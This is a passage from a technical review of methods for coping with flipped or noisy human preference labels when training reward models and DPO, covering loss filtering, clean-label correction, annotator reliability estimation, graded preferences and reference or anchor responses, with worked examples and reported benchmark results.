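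Labels that contradict reward models' rankings can be almost entirely correct. The recheck described earlier covered 50 benchmark pairs that strong reward models often misranked, and it confirmed 98% of the labels. Filtering out those pairs would have discarded almost only correct labels. The benchmark was carefully built, so crowdworkers' labels would probably be less accurate.

Collaborative reward modelling may have this problem. In RewardBench's Chat Hard category, the worse response is often deliberately tempting. With 40% of labels flipped, the collaborative model was less accurate on this category than the standard reward model, scoring 34.9% against 44.1% on HH-RLHF and 54.2% against 59.0% on Skywork-Reward. With 20% flipped, it scored 1.6 points higher than the standard model on HH-RLHF but 1.5 points lower on Skywork-Reward. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss these results, but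 we would expect such a decline if the filter removed hard pairs along with flipped ones.

*FocalPO* (2025) argues for giving hard pairs less weight anyway. It builds on Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects a model's ranking of the pairs it initially misranks, even though the loss gives those pairs the most weight. FocalPO multiplies the DPO loss by a factor that shrinks when the model misranks a pair, so training concentrates on pairs the model already ranks correctly. This inverts focal loss, a method from computer vision that gives difficult examples more weight. Models trained with FocalPO outperformed those trained with DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark.

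If a model can't learn from a pair, down-weighting that pair loses little, even when its label is correct. The benchmark result is consistent with this argument, but flipped labels on many of the misranked pairs would also explain it. It doesn't show that the model ranks difficult pairs any better. A developer who wants a model to favour a short correct proof over a fluent wrong one needs it to learn from exactly the pairs that FocalPO down-weights.

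Filtering can do still more harm when annotators share a bias. Suppose again that they wrongly choose a long, flawed answer over a short, correct one in 60% of such comparisons. The model learns the majority's preference first, so the correct 40% of labels become the exceptions, and a filter that removes exceptions would leave only the wrong labels. Yang and colleagues point out a similar danger with deliberate attacks. As a model fits the attacker's labels, the correct labels that oppose them become harder to fit, and a method that down-weights high losses may suppress the correct labels instead of the attacker's.

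### Using a few clean labels

Clean labels help because they don't depend on the model's own scores. Their simplest use is to audit the filter. If an expert rechecks 100 randomly chosen flagged pairs, a developer can estimate the share of real flips to within about 10 percentage points, then decide whether to drop, reverse or keep the rest.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use clean labels in *CleanRM* to estimate an error rate for every response. Like SelectiveRM, their method uses ratings of single responses, which they argue are easier to collect than comparisons because users already provide them through clicks and likes. The researchers set aside 5% of the training data with clean labels and flipped some of the remaining labels.

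A small network estimates two probabilities for each response: μ, that a good response has the label "bad", and ν, that a bad response has the label "good". The method uses them to convert each recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the true one:

estimated label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ and ν are both 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. Neither is a possible label, but the corrected values average to the true label. A good response is recorded as 1 in 80% of cases, so its average is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1.

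The method then uses optimal transport to compare these estimates with the clean labels on similar responses, and adjusts μ and ν to bring the two closer. Suppose 73% of the noisy labels on a group of similar responses are "good", compared with 88% of the clean ones. Error rates of 20% in both directions would explain the difference. If 73% of the clean labels were also "good", the disagreement would come from the responses themselves, and there would be no reason to suspect the labels. A filter based on loss can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from labeling errors.

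The clean labels alone don't determine both error rates, because the same difference would arise if annotators marked 17% of good responses as bad and made no mistakes on bad ones. Pan and colleagues need a further assumption to prove that their method can recover both rates.

Once CleanRM has the error rates, it trains the reward model on all the noisy labels. Its unbiased loss is like that of robust DPO, but uses separate error rates for each response. CleanRM doesn't drop or reverse any labels, so a hard response with a correct label stays in the training data.

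For the tests, the researchers based each response's chance of a flipped label on another reward model's predictions. They report R², the share of the variation in test labels that a method's predictions explain. An R² of zero is no better than always predicting the average. On HelpSteer, standard training scored −0.187, SelectiveRM 0.286 and CleanRM 0.343. The best competing method, which also used the clean labels, scored 0.291. CleanRM also had the highest R² on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. However, its average absolute error on HelpSteer was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for the best method on that measure.

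Most of the gain on HelpSteer depended on using a separate error rate for each response. With a single rate for the whole dataset, R² fell to 0.100. Clean labels alone were not enough, since several older methods that used them did worse than SelectiveRM, which used none. On UltraFeedback, CleanRM stopped improving at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data.

Better reward models also led to safer output after reinforcement learning. On a set of adversarial prompts, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety with the standard reward model, 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.794 with CleanRM.

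Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work. A version of their method for pairs would need clean comparisons and a way to judge which pairs are similar enough to share an error rate. For the tablet pair, this would mean finding other comparisons where a fuller answer contains a small factual mistake.

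## Using repeated judgements, annotator reliability and strength of preference

A developer without clean labels can ask several people to judge the same pair and keep the majority's choice. Suppose that each annotator is right 70% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

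With majority voting, the calculated flip rate falls from 30% with one annotator to 21.6% with three and 16.3% with five.

However, each extra vote could have gone to a new pair. By the earlier rule that N labels are worth about (1 − 2ε)²N clean ones, 1,000 judgements are worth 160 clean labels if each goes to a different pair, about 108 if the developer takes majorities of three, and 91 with majorities of five. Majority voting does worse because it discards the vote counts, so a 2–1 result and a 3–0 result become the same label. Repeated judgements make most sense when pairs are scarce, when the labels are for a test set, or when the developer wants to learn which annotators and pairs to trust.

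Majority votes also depend on annotators making mistakes independently. In the earlier example of a shared bias towards long, flawed answers, a single annotator is also right 70% of the time, but a majority of three is right on only 76.0% of pairs and a majority of five on 78.6%. On the long-answer pairs, voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 35.2% with three annotators and 31.7% with five, and a very large panel would get nearly all of them wrong.

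### Estimating reliability without known answers

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. A developer can instead estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they agree with the others, and weight their votes accordingly.

Suppose Ana is right on 90% of pairs, Ben on 80% and Cal on 60%, with independent mistakes. Ana and Ben will agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. Only one set of accuracies above one half produces these three agreement rates, so the developer can recover the accuracies without knowing any of the correct answers.

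With many annotators who each judge different pairs, the usual approach is a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the annotators:

1. Trust everyone equally and take the majority's choices as provisional answers.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Recompute the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.
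4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In the example, the first round estimates the accuracies at 88%, 86% and 70%. With enough pairs, later rounds bring these estimates to the true values. Each vote then has a weight of log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which is 2.20 for Ana, 1.39 for Ben and 0.41 for Cal. If Ana prefers response A while Ben and Cal prefer response B, Ana's vote outweighs the other two combined, and response A has a 60% probability of being better.

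Shared mistakes bias this method too. If Ben and Cal both favour long answers, they agree more often, and the method counts that agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

### RE-PO: checking annotators against the language model

Most preference pairs have only one label, so there is often no second annotator to compare with. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, first posted as Robust Preference Optimization, use the language model in training as the other judge. Let p be the model's probability that a faithful label would match the recorded one, and let η be the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the recorded label is correct is

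w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model scores the item labelled as preferred 2 points below the other, so p is 0.119. If the annotator's reliability is 95%, the label is still probably correct, with w = 0.72. At 80% reliability, w drops to 0.35. The method trains on both orders of the pair, with weight w on the recorded order and 1 − w on the reverse. It then updates each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels.

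For an annotator with 80% reliability, this affects the scores in the same way as the flipping-aware loss with a flip probability of 0.2. However, Cao and colleagues estimate the flip probability from who labelled the pair rather than from its content.

One suspect label is for a prompt that asks for only a topic number from 1 to 14. The chosen response gives the correct number, then invents and answers a long series of further questions. The rejected response gives the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimates a 3.7% probability that this label is correct.

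Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable. In a test with a small model and randomly flipped labels, the estimates stayed close to the true reliabilities, but random flips are the easiest kind to detect.

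The main experiments used data without annotator identities, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one annotator, which amounts to estimating a single flip rate. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 35.5% with RE-PO, compared with 28.5% with standard DPO, 29.7% with label smoothing and 28.1% with robust DPO. For Llama-3-8B, RE-PO raised the win rate from 40.8% to 44.1%. Adding RE-PO to three other preference-training methods improved all of them on both models, but label smoothing did better in two of the six cases.

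The 7-point gain for Mistral is the best result from eight combinations of starting reliability and update speed, all scored on the same benchmark. The other seven combinations gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points, and that range is probably a better guide to what a developer could expect.

Cao and colleagues estimated each annotator's reliability on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. They did not compare this with using one reliability for all annotators, so it is unclear how much the gain depended on knowing who gave each label.

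### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization: checking annotators against each other

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotators' reliability from their votes alone, before any training. In its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), annotators can answer that A is better, that B is better, or that the two are tied. RGPO estimates how often each annotator gives each answer when the true answer is A, B or a tie. This can reveal habits that a single accuracy figure would not show, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult. An annotator's reliability is the average of their accuracy in each of the three cases.

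The method discards pairs whose most probable answer is a tie. It weights the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agree, ignoring tie votes. With the setting used in the main tests and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a 3–1 vote gets 0.59. The weight never falls below 0.5, so a closely divided pair counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

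On MultiPref, the method raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 35.6% with standard DPO to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 1.1 points, but the Arena-Hard win rate fell by 1.1 points.

RGPO's largest gain was for Llama trained on HelpSteer2. SimPO, a DPO variant, cut the model's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% before any preference training to 6.1%. RGPO raised it to 26.1%, still well below the original score.

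RGPO classed 29.0% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% under equal voting, so part of its benefit may come from discarding contested pairs. The researchers tested a simpler filter that removed the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence. This filter raised the Arena-Hard win rate to 45.2%, an increase about half as large as RGPO's. Dropping every pair with a split vote would have been a closer comparison.

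The HelpSteer2 results raise a similar doubt. That dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first judgements on each pair as coming from one annotator, all the second judgements as coming from another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but the positions don't correspond to individual people, so gains on this data can't come from knowing which people are careful.

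Estimated reliability also differs from measured accuracy. Using RGPO, Huang and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.646 for 227 MultiPref annotators, while RE-PO's estimates for the same people clustered near 1. RE-PO started everyone at a high value and compared them with a model learning from their own labels, whereas RGPO compared annotators with each other and counted ties as a third answer. The lowest RGPO scores mostly belonged to people who had judged very few pairs, so dismissing annotators because of these scores would be unwise.

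### Recording ties and slight preferences

A single annotator can also provide more information than a choice between two responses. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 graded the strength of each preference on four levels. Meta then merged the top two levels and discarded the pairs in the other two.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, keep ties by adding a margin α to the Bradley-Terry model:

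P(A preferred) = σ(gap − α)
P(B preferred) = σ(−gap − α)

The remaining probability belongs to a tie. With α = 0.5, two responses tie 24% of the time when their scores are equal and 11% of the time when their scores differ by 2. Training on a tie moves the two scores closer together. With standard DPO, one response in the same pair would have to be labelled the winner, and training would push the scores apart.

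Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on human votes from a public chatbot comparison site, with ties making up 17% of the pairs. TODO ranked 78.5% of test pairs correctly and DPO 76.3%. Without ties in the training data, DPO was slightly ahead, at 77.5% to 76.8%, as we would expect if TODO's benefit comes from handling near ties properly. TODO does not protect against a flipped label on a clear pair, and its margin slightly increases the effect of such a label on training.

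Liu and colleagues argue that a margin is an unnecessary extra setting, and that more levels would require more of them. They convert each grade into a share of people who would prefer response A. "Better" becomes 100%, "slightly better" 75% and "same" 50%. If z is that share, the loss is

loss = z × loss(A preferred) + (1 − z) × loss(B preferred)

This is label smoothing with a different amount for each pair. A "slightly better" label stops widening the gap at 1.10, where σ(gap) = 0.75, which limits the damage if the label is wrong.

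The conversion assumes that annotators' grades average out to the true share. Liu and colleagues compare this to a 1907 report on a contest to guess an ox's weight, where the average of 787 guesses was within a pound of the truth. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. But that instruction changes the question from what an annotator prefers to what they think others prefer.

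The test of the method used grades generated from the scores of a 27-billion-parameter reward model. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on two-way labels scored 76.7% on RewardBench. Adding ties raised this to 80.2%, and using five levels raised it to 81.0%. The simulated grades were unbiased by design, so the experiment shows what finer grades could add under ideal conditions rather than what people's grades would add.

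### Making a strong preference count for more

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators mark one response in each pair as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. They averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result to get a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three judgements differed widely, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect, though removing judgements that disagreed was bound to raise it.

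Averaging did not remove every bias. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second responses may have been better, but annotators may also have favoured whichever they read last.

Wang and colleagues compared the standard loss with two that use the strength m:

margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)
scaled loss = −m log σ(gap)

The table shows how strongly each label widens the gap, and it includes the ordinal loss from Liu and colleagues. "Slight" means m = 1 or a 75% share, and "strong" means m = 3 or a 100% share.

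| Loss | Slight, gap of 0 | Strong, gap of 0 | Slight, gap of 2 | Strong, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ordinal | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.12 |

Under the scaled loss, a slight preference always has a third of the weight of a strong one. Under the margin loss, it has about three quarters of the weight at the start of training. This difference may explain why the scaled loss did better. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench with the scaled loss and 91.5 with either the standard or the margin loss. The advantage largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the same losses for DPO, where Arena-Hard scores were 52.9 with the scaled loss and 52.8 with the standard one.

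Strength of preference measures an annotator's confidence, and annotators can be confident when they are wrong. If the annotator in the tablet example had marked the longer answer "much better", scaling the loss by strength would have tripled the harm.

Fixed grades also assume that "slightly better" means the same to everyone. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), avoids this by comparing preferences only within a group, such as the judgements of one annotator. It ranks the group's comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward gaps to follow the same order. For a strong preference with gap g₁ and a weaker one with gap g₂, the probability of that ranking is

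[exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1)] × [exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)]

The formula gives 0.49 if the gaps are 2 and 1, but 0.22 if they are 1 and 2, so training favours a larger gap for the stronger preference. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The ranking can come from any sign of preference strength. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so Kaufmann and colleagues first tried response time. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, the method matched a standard reward model with 61–83% of the data. Response time did not help on MultiPref. The researchers suggest that its annotators spent much of their time grading and explaining their choices, which obscured how quickly they had chosen.

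Using agreement among MultiPref's four annotators added 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, while using individual annotators' stated strength of preference added 0.6, which could easily be chance. This may help to explain Wang and colleagues' result, since their strength scores were averages over several people and so partly measured agreement. If so, much of the value of strength scores still depends on paying for repeated judgements.

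### When the minority isn't mistaken

These methods lower the weight of annotators who often disagree with the rest, but some of those annotators are reporting a real preference. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2026) objects that merging several people's labels into one creates an "artificial consensus", and argues for preserving human disagreement as an end in itself.

Estimating reliability can make this problem worse than a plain vote does. Suppose most annotators prefer detailed answers, a minority prefers short ones, and length decides the choice on a third of the pairs. If everyone reports their own preference correctly 90% of the time, the minority's labels match the majority's preference 63% of the time. Treating that figure as the minority's reliability gives their votes about a quarter of the weight of the majority's, even on factual questions where they are just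 as accurate. If an annotator's estimated reliability falls below one half, RE-PO treats their label as evidence for the opposite preference.

Huang and colleagues reply that their estimated "true" preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer. Their method also gives divided pairs less weight, which limits how strongly the model learns the majority's taste. But it measures division after weighting the votes by reliability, so a pair counts as less divided when the dissenter is rated less reliable. In a 3–1 vote, if the dissenter's reliability is 0.4 and everyone else's is 0.8, the pair's weight rises from 0.59 to 0.69.

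A stronger defence is that many disagreements are about fact rather than taste. In the tablet example, only one of the two answers gives the right times, so counting a careless vote equally helps no one. Reliability estimates are therefore safest on questions with checkable answers. A developer could estimate reliability from those questions alone, so that annotators with unusual taste in style don't lose influence over matters of fact.

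Annotator identities also make it possible to check how often low-rated annotators agree with each other. Annotators who choose at random agree about half the time, while two people who prefer short answers in the example above would agree on 82% of the pairs where length decides. High agreement among low-rated annotators is a reason to read the responses they chose and rejected before reducing their weight, because only the content can show whether they share a preference or a mistake.

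When the disagreement does reflect different preferences, developers can train on the vote shares instead of the winner. A 70–30 split then corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, so the model doesn't learn to treat the majority's choice as certain. Zhang and colleagues developed methods to identify divisive pairs so that developers can reduce those pairs' influence on training and evaluation.

A single gap still can't show whether everyone mildly prefers the same response or two groups hold strong, opposite views. A default answer might suit the first case, but in the second the assistant may do better to ask what the user wants. Comparing responses separately with a common reference response can help distinguish average reward from disagreement, provided the developer has kept the individual votes.

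## Comparing answers with a reference response

A third response to the same prompt can help a developer catch an error in a single label. Suppose an annotator marks response A as better than response B. The developer asks for two more judgements, comparing each response with a reference response R, and annotators prefer R to A and B to R. The three labels form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy them all. How strongly this suggests that the original label is wrong depends on where R ranks and why annotators err.

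### Three labels that form a circle

Suppose the developer knows that R is better than one of the two responses and worse than the other, and that each label independently has a 30% chance of being flipped. Only two orders are possible. If A is best and B is worst, the first label is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063

If B is best and A is worst, the first label is wrong and the other two are right:

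0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147

If both orders were equally likely beforehand, the chance that B is better is now 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063), or 70%, up from 30% before the two extra judgements.

Each comparison with R acts as another vote on A against B, so the circle amounts to a 2–1 majority against the original label. Among 1,000 pairs with 300 flipped labels, about 210 would produce a circle, and 147 of those would be flipped. Reversing all 210 would reduce the number of flipped labels from 300 to 216.

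This reasoning fails if the developer is wrong about where R ranks. When R is better than both responses, or worse than both, the comparisons with R are equally probable whichever of A and B is better. Only the direct label then helps to rank A and B, and it gives A a 70% chance of being better. If all six orders of the three responses are equally likely, A's chance is 57%. A developer who wrongly assumes that R lies in the middle would therefore reverse labels that are usually correct.

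A steady bias may not produce a circle. In the tablet example, a suitable R would be a four-sentence answer with both times right. It is worse than the short correct answer, because the prompt asked for one sentence, but better than the long answer with the wrong time. An annotator comparing the two long answers may notice that they differ in one time and correctly prefer R. But an annotator who favours fuller answers will also prefer R to the short one. Together with the original mistake, these choices rank R first, the long wrong answer second and the short correct answer last, which is a consistent order, so the flipped label goes unnoticed.

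### Why the check fails on near ties

Random flips are as common in comparisons with the reference R as in the direct comparison of A and B. But when R falls between A and B in quality, it is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so ordinary variation in close choices is more common in comparisons with R. We derive the resulting limit below ourselves, and it is not a published result.

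Let g be the size of the reward gap between A and B, and let R lie exactly midway, at a distance of g/2 from each. We can measure the evidence in a label by comparing its probability if A is better with its probability if B is better, and taking the logarithm of the ratio. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

evidence from "A over B" = log( σ(g) / σ(−g) ) = g

evidence from "R over A" = log( σ(−g/2) / σ(g/2) ) = −g/2

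evidence from "B over R" = log( σ(−g/2) / σ(g/2) ) = −g/2

The three add up to zero for any gap, so the two contrary comparisons cancel the original label but can't overturn it, which leaves A and B equally likely to be better. This holds even when R isn't exactly midway. For any three scores, the circle is equally likely however we assign those scores to the responses, so it is no evidence for one order over another.

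The table gives the chance that A is better than B after an annotator has preferred A. In both columns, the direct label alone is 70% reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of 0.85 between A and B, so comparing either one with a reference response R midway between them is only 60% reliable.

| Comparisons with R | Random flips | Bradley-Terry choices |
|---|---|---|
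| Both support A | 93% | 84% |
| One supports A, one supports B | 70% | 70% |
| Both support B | 30% | 50% |

Real annotators make both kinds of error. Suppose they choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and then 10% of their labels are flipped at random. When a circle appears on a clear pair with a gap of 6, B has an 82% chance of being better. On a near tie with a gap of 0.5, the chance is 50%. Circles are also more common on near ties, appearing on about 24% of those pairs and 9% of the clear ones. An intermediate reference is therefore more useful for correcting careless errors than for correcting errors on near ties. A developer who can't tell which kind of error caused a circle would be safer dropping the pair or recording a tie than reversing the label.

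Comparisons with a midway reference may also make poor training pairs. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, recommends a difference of 2 or 3 points between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, because smaller differences add noise and larger ones lead to overfitting. A midway reference would split a pair that differs by 3 points into two pairs that each differ by 1.5 points.

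### Middling responses in published methods

The published tests use baseline responses, gold answers or anchors. None of them inserts a middling response to check a label, though two methods use something like an intermediate response for other purposes.

*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) has a language model edit the rejected response, using the chosen one as a guide and changing only the parts that people would disprefer. The edited version replaces the chosen response in training, so the pair differs mainly in what matters. This helps the model learn from a correct label, but it could also strengthen the effect of a flipped one. If an annotator had chosen the long answer in the tablet example, the editing model might change "11 pm" to "10 pm" in the short one, and training would then focus on teaching the wrong time.

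In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) train on ranked lists of five responses. Each response except the first and last counts partly as preferred and partly as less preferred. Under their weights, the third response receives 20% of the total weight on preferred responses and 13% of the total weight on less preferred ones. A reward model supplies the rankings, and they keep only lists whose neighbouring scores are well separated. The middle responses therefore add detail to a ranking that is already treated as reliable.

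### Subtracting the reward of baseline responses

An early design, contrastive rewards, compares each new response with what the language model could already write. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled up to five baseline responses to each prompt before reinforcement learning began, and scored them with the reward model. During training, the reward for a new response y was

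contrastive reward = r(y) − average reward of the baseline responses

Subtracting the average baseline reward can't correct a misranked pair. If the reward model gives the long wrong answer 2 and the short correct one 0, and the baselines average 1, the new rewards are 1 and −1, so the wrong answer still leads by 2 points.

Subtracting the baseline score changes how rewards compare between prompts. Suppose the baseline responses average 5 on an easy prompt and −1 on a hard one. A new response that scores 5 then gets a reward of 0 on the easy prompt and 6 on the hard one, so training concentrates on prompts where the model has improved.

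Shen and colleagues also prove that when rewards are either 0 or 1, the expected contrastive reward contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁. Here c₀ is the probability that the reward model gives a bad response a reward of 1, and c₁ is the probability that it gives a good response a reward of 0. The factor is 0.6 when both error rates are 0.2. The researchers interpret this factor as a penalty on prompts where the reward model is unreliable.

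But the ordinary reward already contains the same factor. A response that is good with probability p has an average reward of c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p. Subtracting the baselines removes c₀, the undeserved reward that bad responses get, but p is still multiplied by 1 − c₀ − c₁.

The researchers tested the method on 7-billion-parameter Llama models, using the original labels of three preference datasets. GPT-4 compared the outputs, and three people judged the cases where it rated them as tied or where its choice depended on their order. With five baselines, the method's win rate against standard reinforcement learning exceeded its loss rate by 17.7 percentage points for harmlessness and 28.0 for summaries. For helpfulness, the paper reports a lead of 23.0 points in one place and 18.5 in another. The larger figure may be a copying error, because its win, tie and loss rates are identical to those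 reported for the comparison with DPO on summaries.

With a single baseline, the leads shrank to only 2.9 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for summaries. Shen and colleagues attribute this to randomness in sampling one response. Each of these tests used about 100 prompts, so the leads with five baselines have margins of error of roughly 13 to 18 points.

Subtracting the reference response's reward is now much less useful. GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. The reference reward is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting it as well makes no difference.

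### Adding a trusted gold response

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, add a "gold" response that they trust to be good. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β log π(chosen) − β log π(rejected)) − α log π(gold)

where α sets the weight of the gold response. The first term resembles the DPO loss without its frozen reference model. The second trains the model to imitate the gold response.

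The formula doesn't compare the gold response with the other two, so the method can't reveal a flipped label. The flipped label still pushes the model towards the worse response, while the gold response pulls it towards a good one. Whether the gold response is better than the chosen one also doesn't seem to matter much. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 52.2% with a better gold response and 51.5% when the gold and chosen responses had equal scores. The score on Arena-Hard rose from 6.7% to 8.2%.

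To test how Triple Preference Optimization handles noisy labels, researchers took 40,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in either half or all of the pairs, leaving the gold (reference) responses unchanged. For comparison, they ran DPO on a model they had first fine-tuned on the same gold responses. With every pair swapped, DPO's scores on GSM8K and Arena-Hard fell to zero. Triple Preference Optimization also got worse but kept what the researchers call acceptable performance, which they attribute to the loss term that uses the gold responses.

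That explanation is plausible, but it means the experiment shows that clean examples help rather than that the method corrects labels, since neither condition leaves a correct majority of labels to learn from. DPO had access to the same gold responses, but only before the noisy stage, so the flipped labels could undo what the model had learned. Adding the gold term to DPO throughout training would show whether the rest of the new loss contributes anything.

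Another of their experiments shows that extra gold responses can improve DPO's results without any change to the preference labels. With 10,000 prompts, DPO scored 36.7% on GSM8K and Triple Preference Optimization scored 52.2%. When the researchers fine-tuned DPO's starting model on 20,000 gold responses instead of 10,000, DPO's score rose to 49.8%, closing 13.1 points of the 15.5-point gap, but with 40,000 it was 46.8%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on the quality of the rejected ones.

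Saeidi and colleagues also ran the published test that comes closest to using a middling response. They took five ranked responses, used the best as gold and the worst as rejected, and tried the second, third and fourth in turn as the chosen response. The Arena-Hard scores were 42.0%, 42.4% and 38.9%, respectively. They suggest that the third-placed response did best because the method resists noise in the rankings. But its 0.4-point lead over the second-placed response, on 500 prompts, could easily be chance. The test also used the middling response as the chosen one, not to check whether the chosen one was labelled correctly.

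### Counting wins against anchor responses

A reward based on a single reference can't easily distinguish between two responses that are both better than that reference. *RRC* (Ranking-based Reward Construction; Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing each response with several anchors.

Their judge is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before naming the better of two responses. They trained it on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs, so it may have learned from flipped labels. The reward from such a judge is usually its probability that a new response is better than one written by the current language model. But once the judge's reasoning has reached a verdict, this probability is often close to 0 or 1, so two winning responses of different quality can receive nearly the same reward.

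With anchors, the reward is a count:

reward of y = 0.1 × number of anchors that y beats

A fixed copy of the language model generates the anchors before training. The main experiments used eight anchors and eight new responses for each prompt.

Counting wins against the anchors limits the effect of any one wrong judgement. Suppose response A is really better than six of the eight anchors and response B is better than three, and the judge errs independently in 20% of comparisons. A direct comparison would put B ahead 20% of the time. Counting wins against the anchors would put B ahead about 8% of the time and produce a tie 13% of the time. As with majority voting, this protection depends on independent errors.

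The researchers used these rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 35.8% with the single-reference reward and 39.4% with anchors. Taking the majority of eight verdicts on each comparison raised it to 41.3%. Anchors also did better when each method made the same number of calls to a 3-billion-parameter judge, reaching 35.8% compared with 32.8% for the single-reference reward, so extra judge calls don't explain the whole gain.

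The anchors seem to matter less than counting wins. Wang and colleagues tried a version without anchors, in which the eight new responses compete with each other and earn a reward for each win. With the larger judge, its win rate was 38.7%, close to the 39.4% with anchors. Across the four combinations of judge size and response style that they tested without repeated verdicts, adding anchors changed the win rate by between −0.6 and +0.7 points.

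The version without anchors also removes circles directly. Suppose the judge gives eight verdicts on each pair, and prefers R to A by 8–0, B to R by 7–1 and A to B by 5–3. The method accepts the most lopsided results first, so it ranks R above A and B above R. It then discards the 5–3 result for A over B, because accepting it would complete the circle. Leaving out this step lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one.

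This procedure relies on the vote margins, so it doesn't require knowing where R ranks. But all eight verdicts come from the same judge, so a wide margin shows that the judge is consistent, not that it is right. The remedy was applied to a model's verdicts during reinforcement learning and would need separate testing on human labels.

### Thresholds as anchors

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses two anchors to help a reward model separate how good a response is from how much people disagree about it. Each anchor is a quality threshold for a single response, rather than another response to compare it with.

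Their reward model predicts an average reward r and a spread s for each response. The probability that people prefer A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine either quantity. The thresholds supply the missing scale. For a threshold τ, the probability that a response exceeds it is Φ((r − τ) / s).

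Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 16% chance of exceeding 2, its average reward is 1 and its spread is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. Two thresholds can distinguish these cases from others with a different average and spread, which one threshold could not do.

The training loss is the usual loss on preference pairs plus a term for the threshold labels. An existing reward model or a language model judge scores each response, and the researchers use the score to label the response as below, between or above the thresholds.

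The method targets disagreement, but the threshold labels could also counteract some flipped labels. If an annotator mistakenly prefers A, but A falls below the lower threshold and B above the higher one, the threshold term pushes the rewards of both responses in the right direction. It helps much less when both responses fall in the same band, as near ties usually will.

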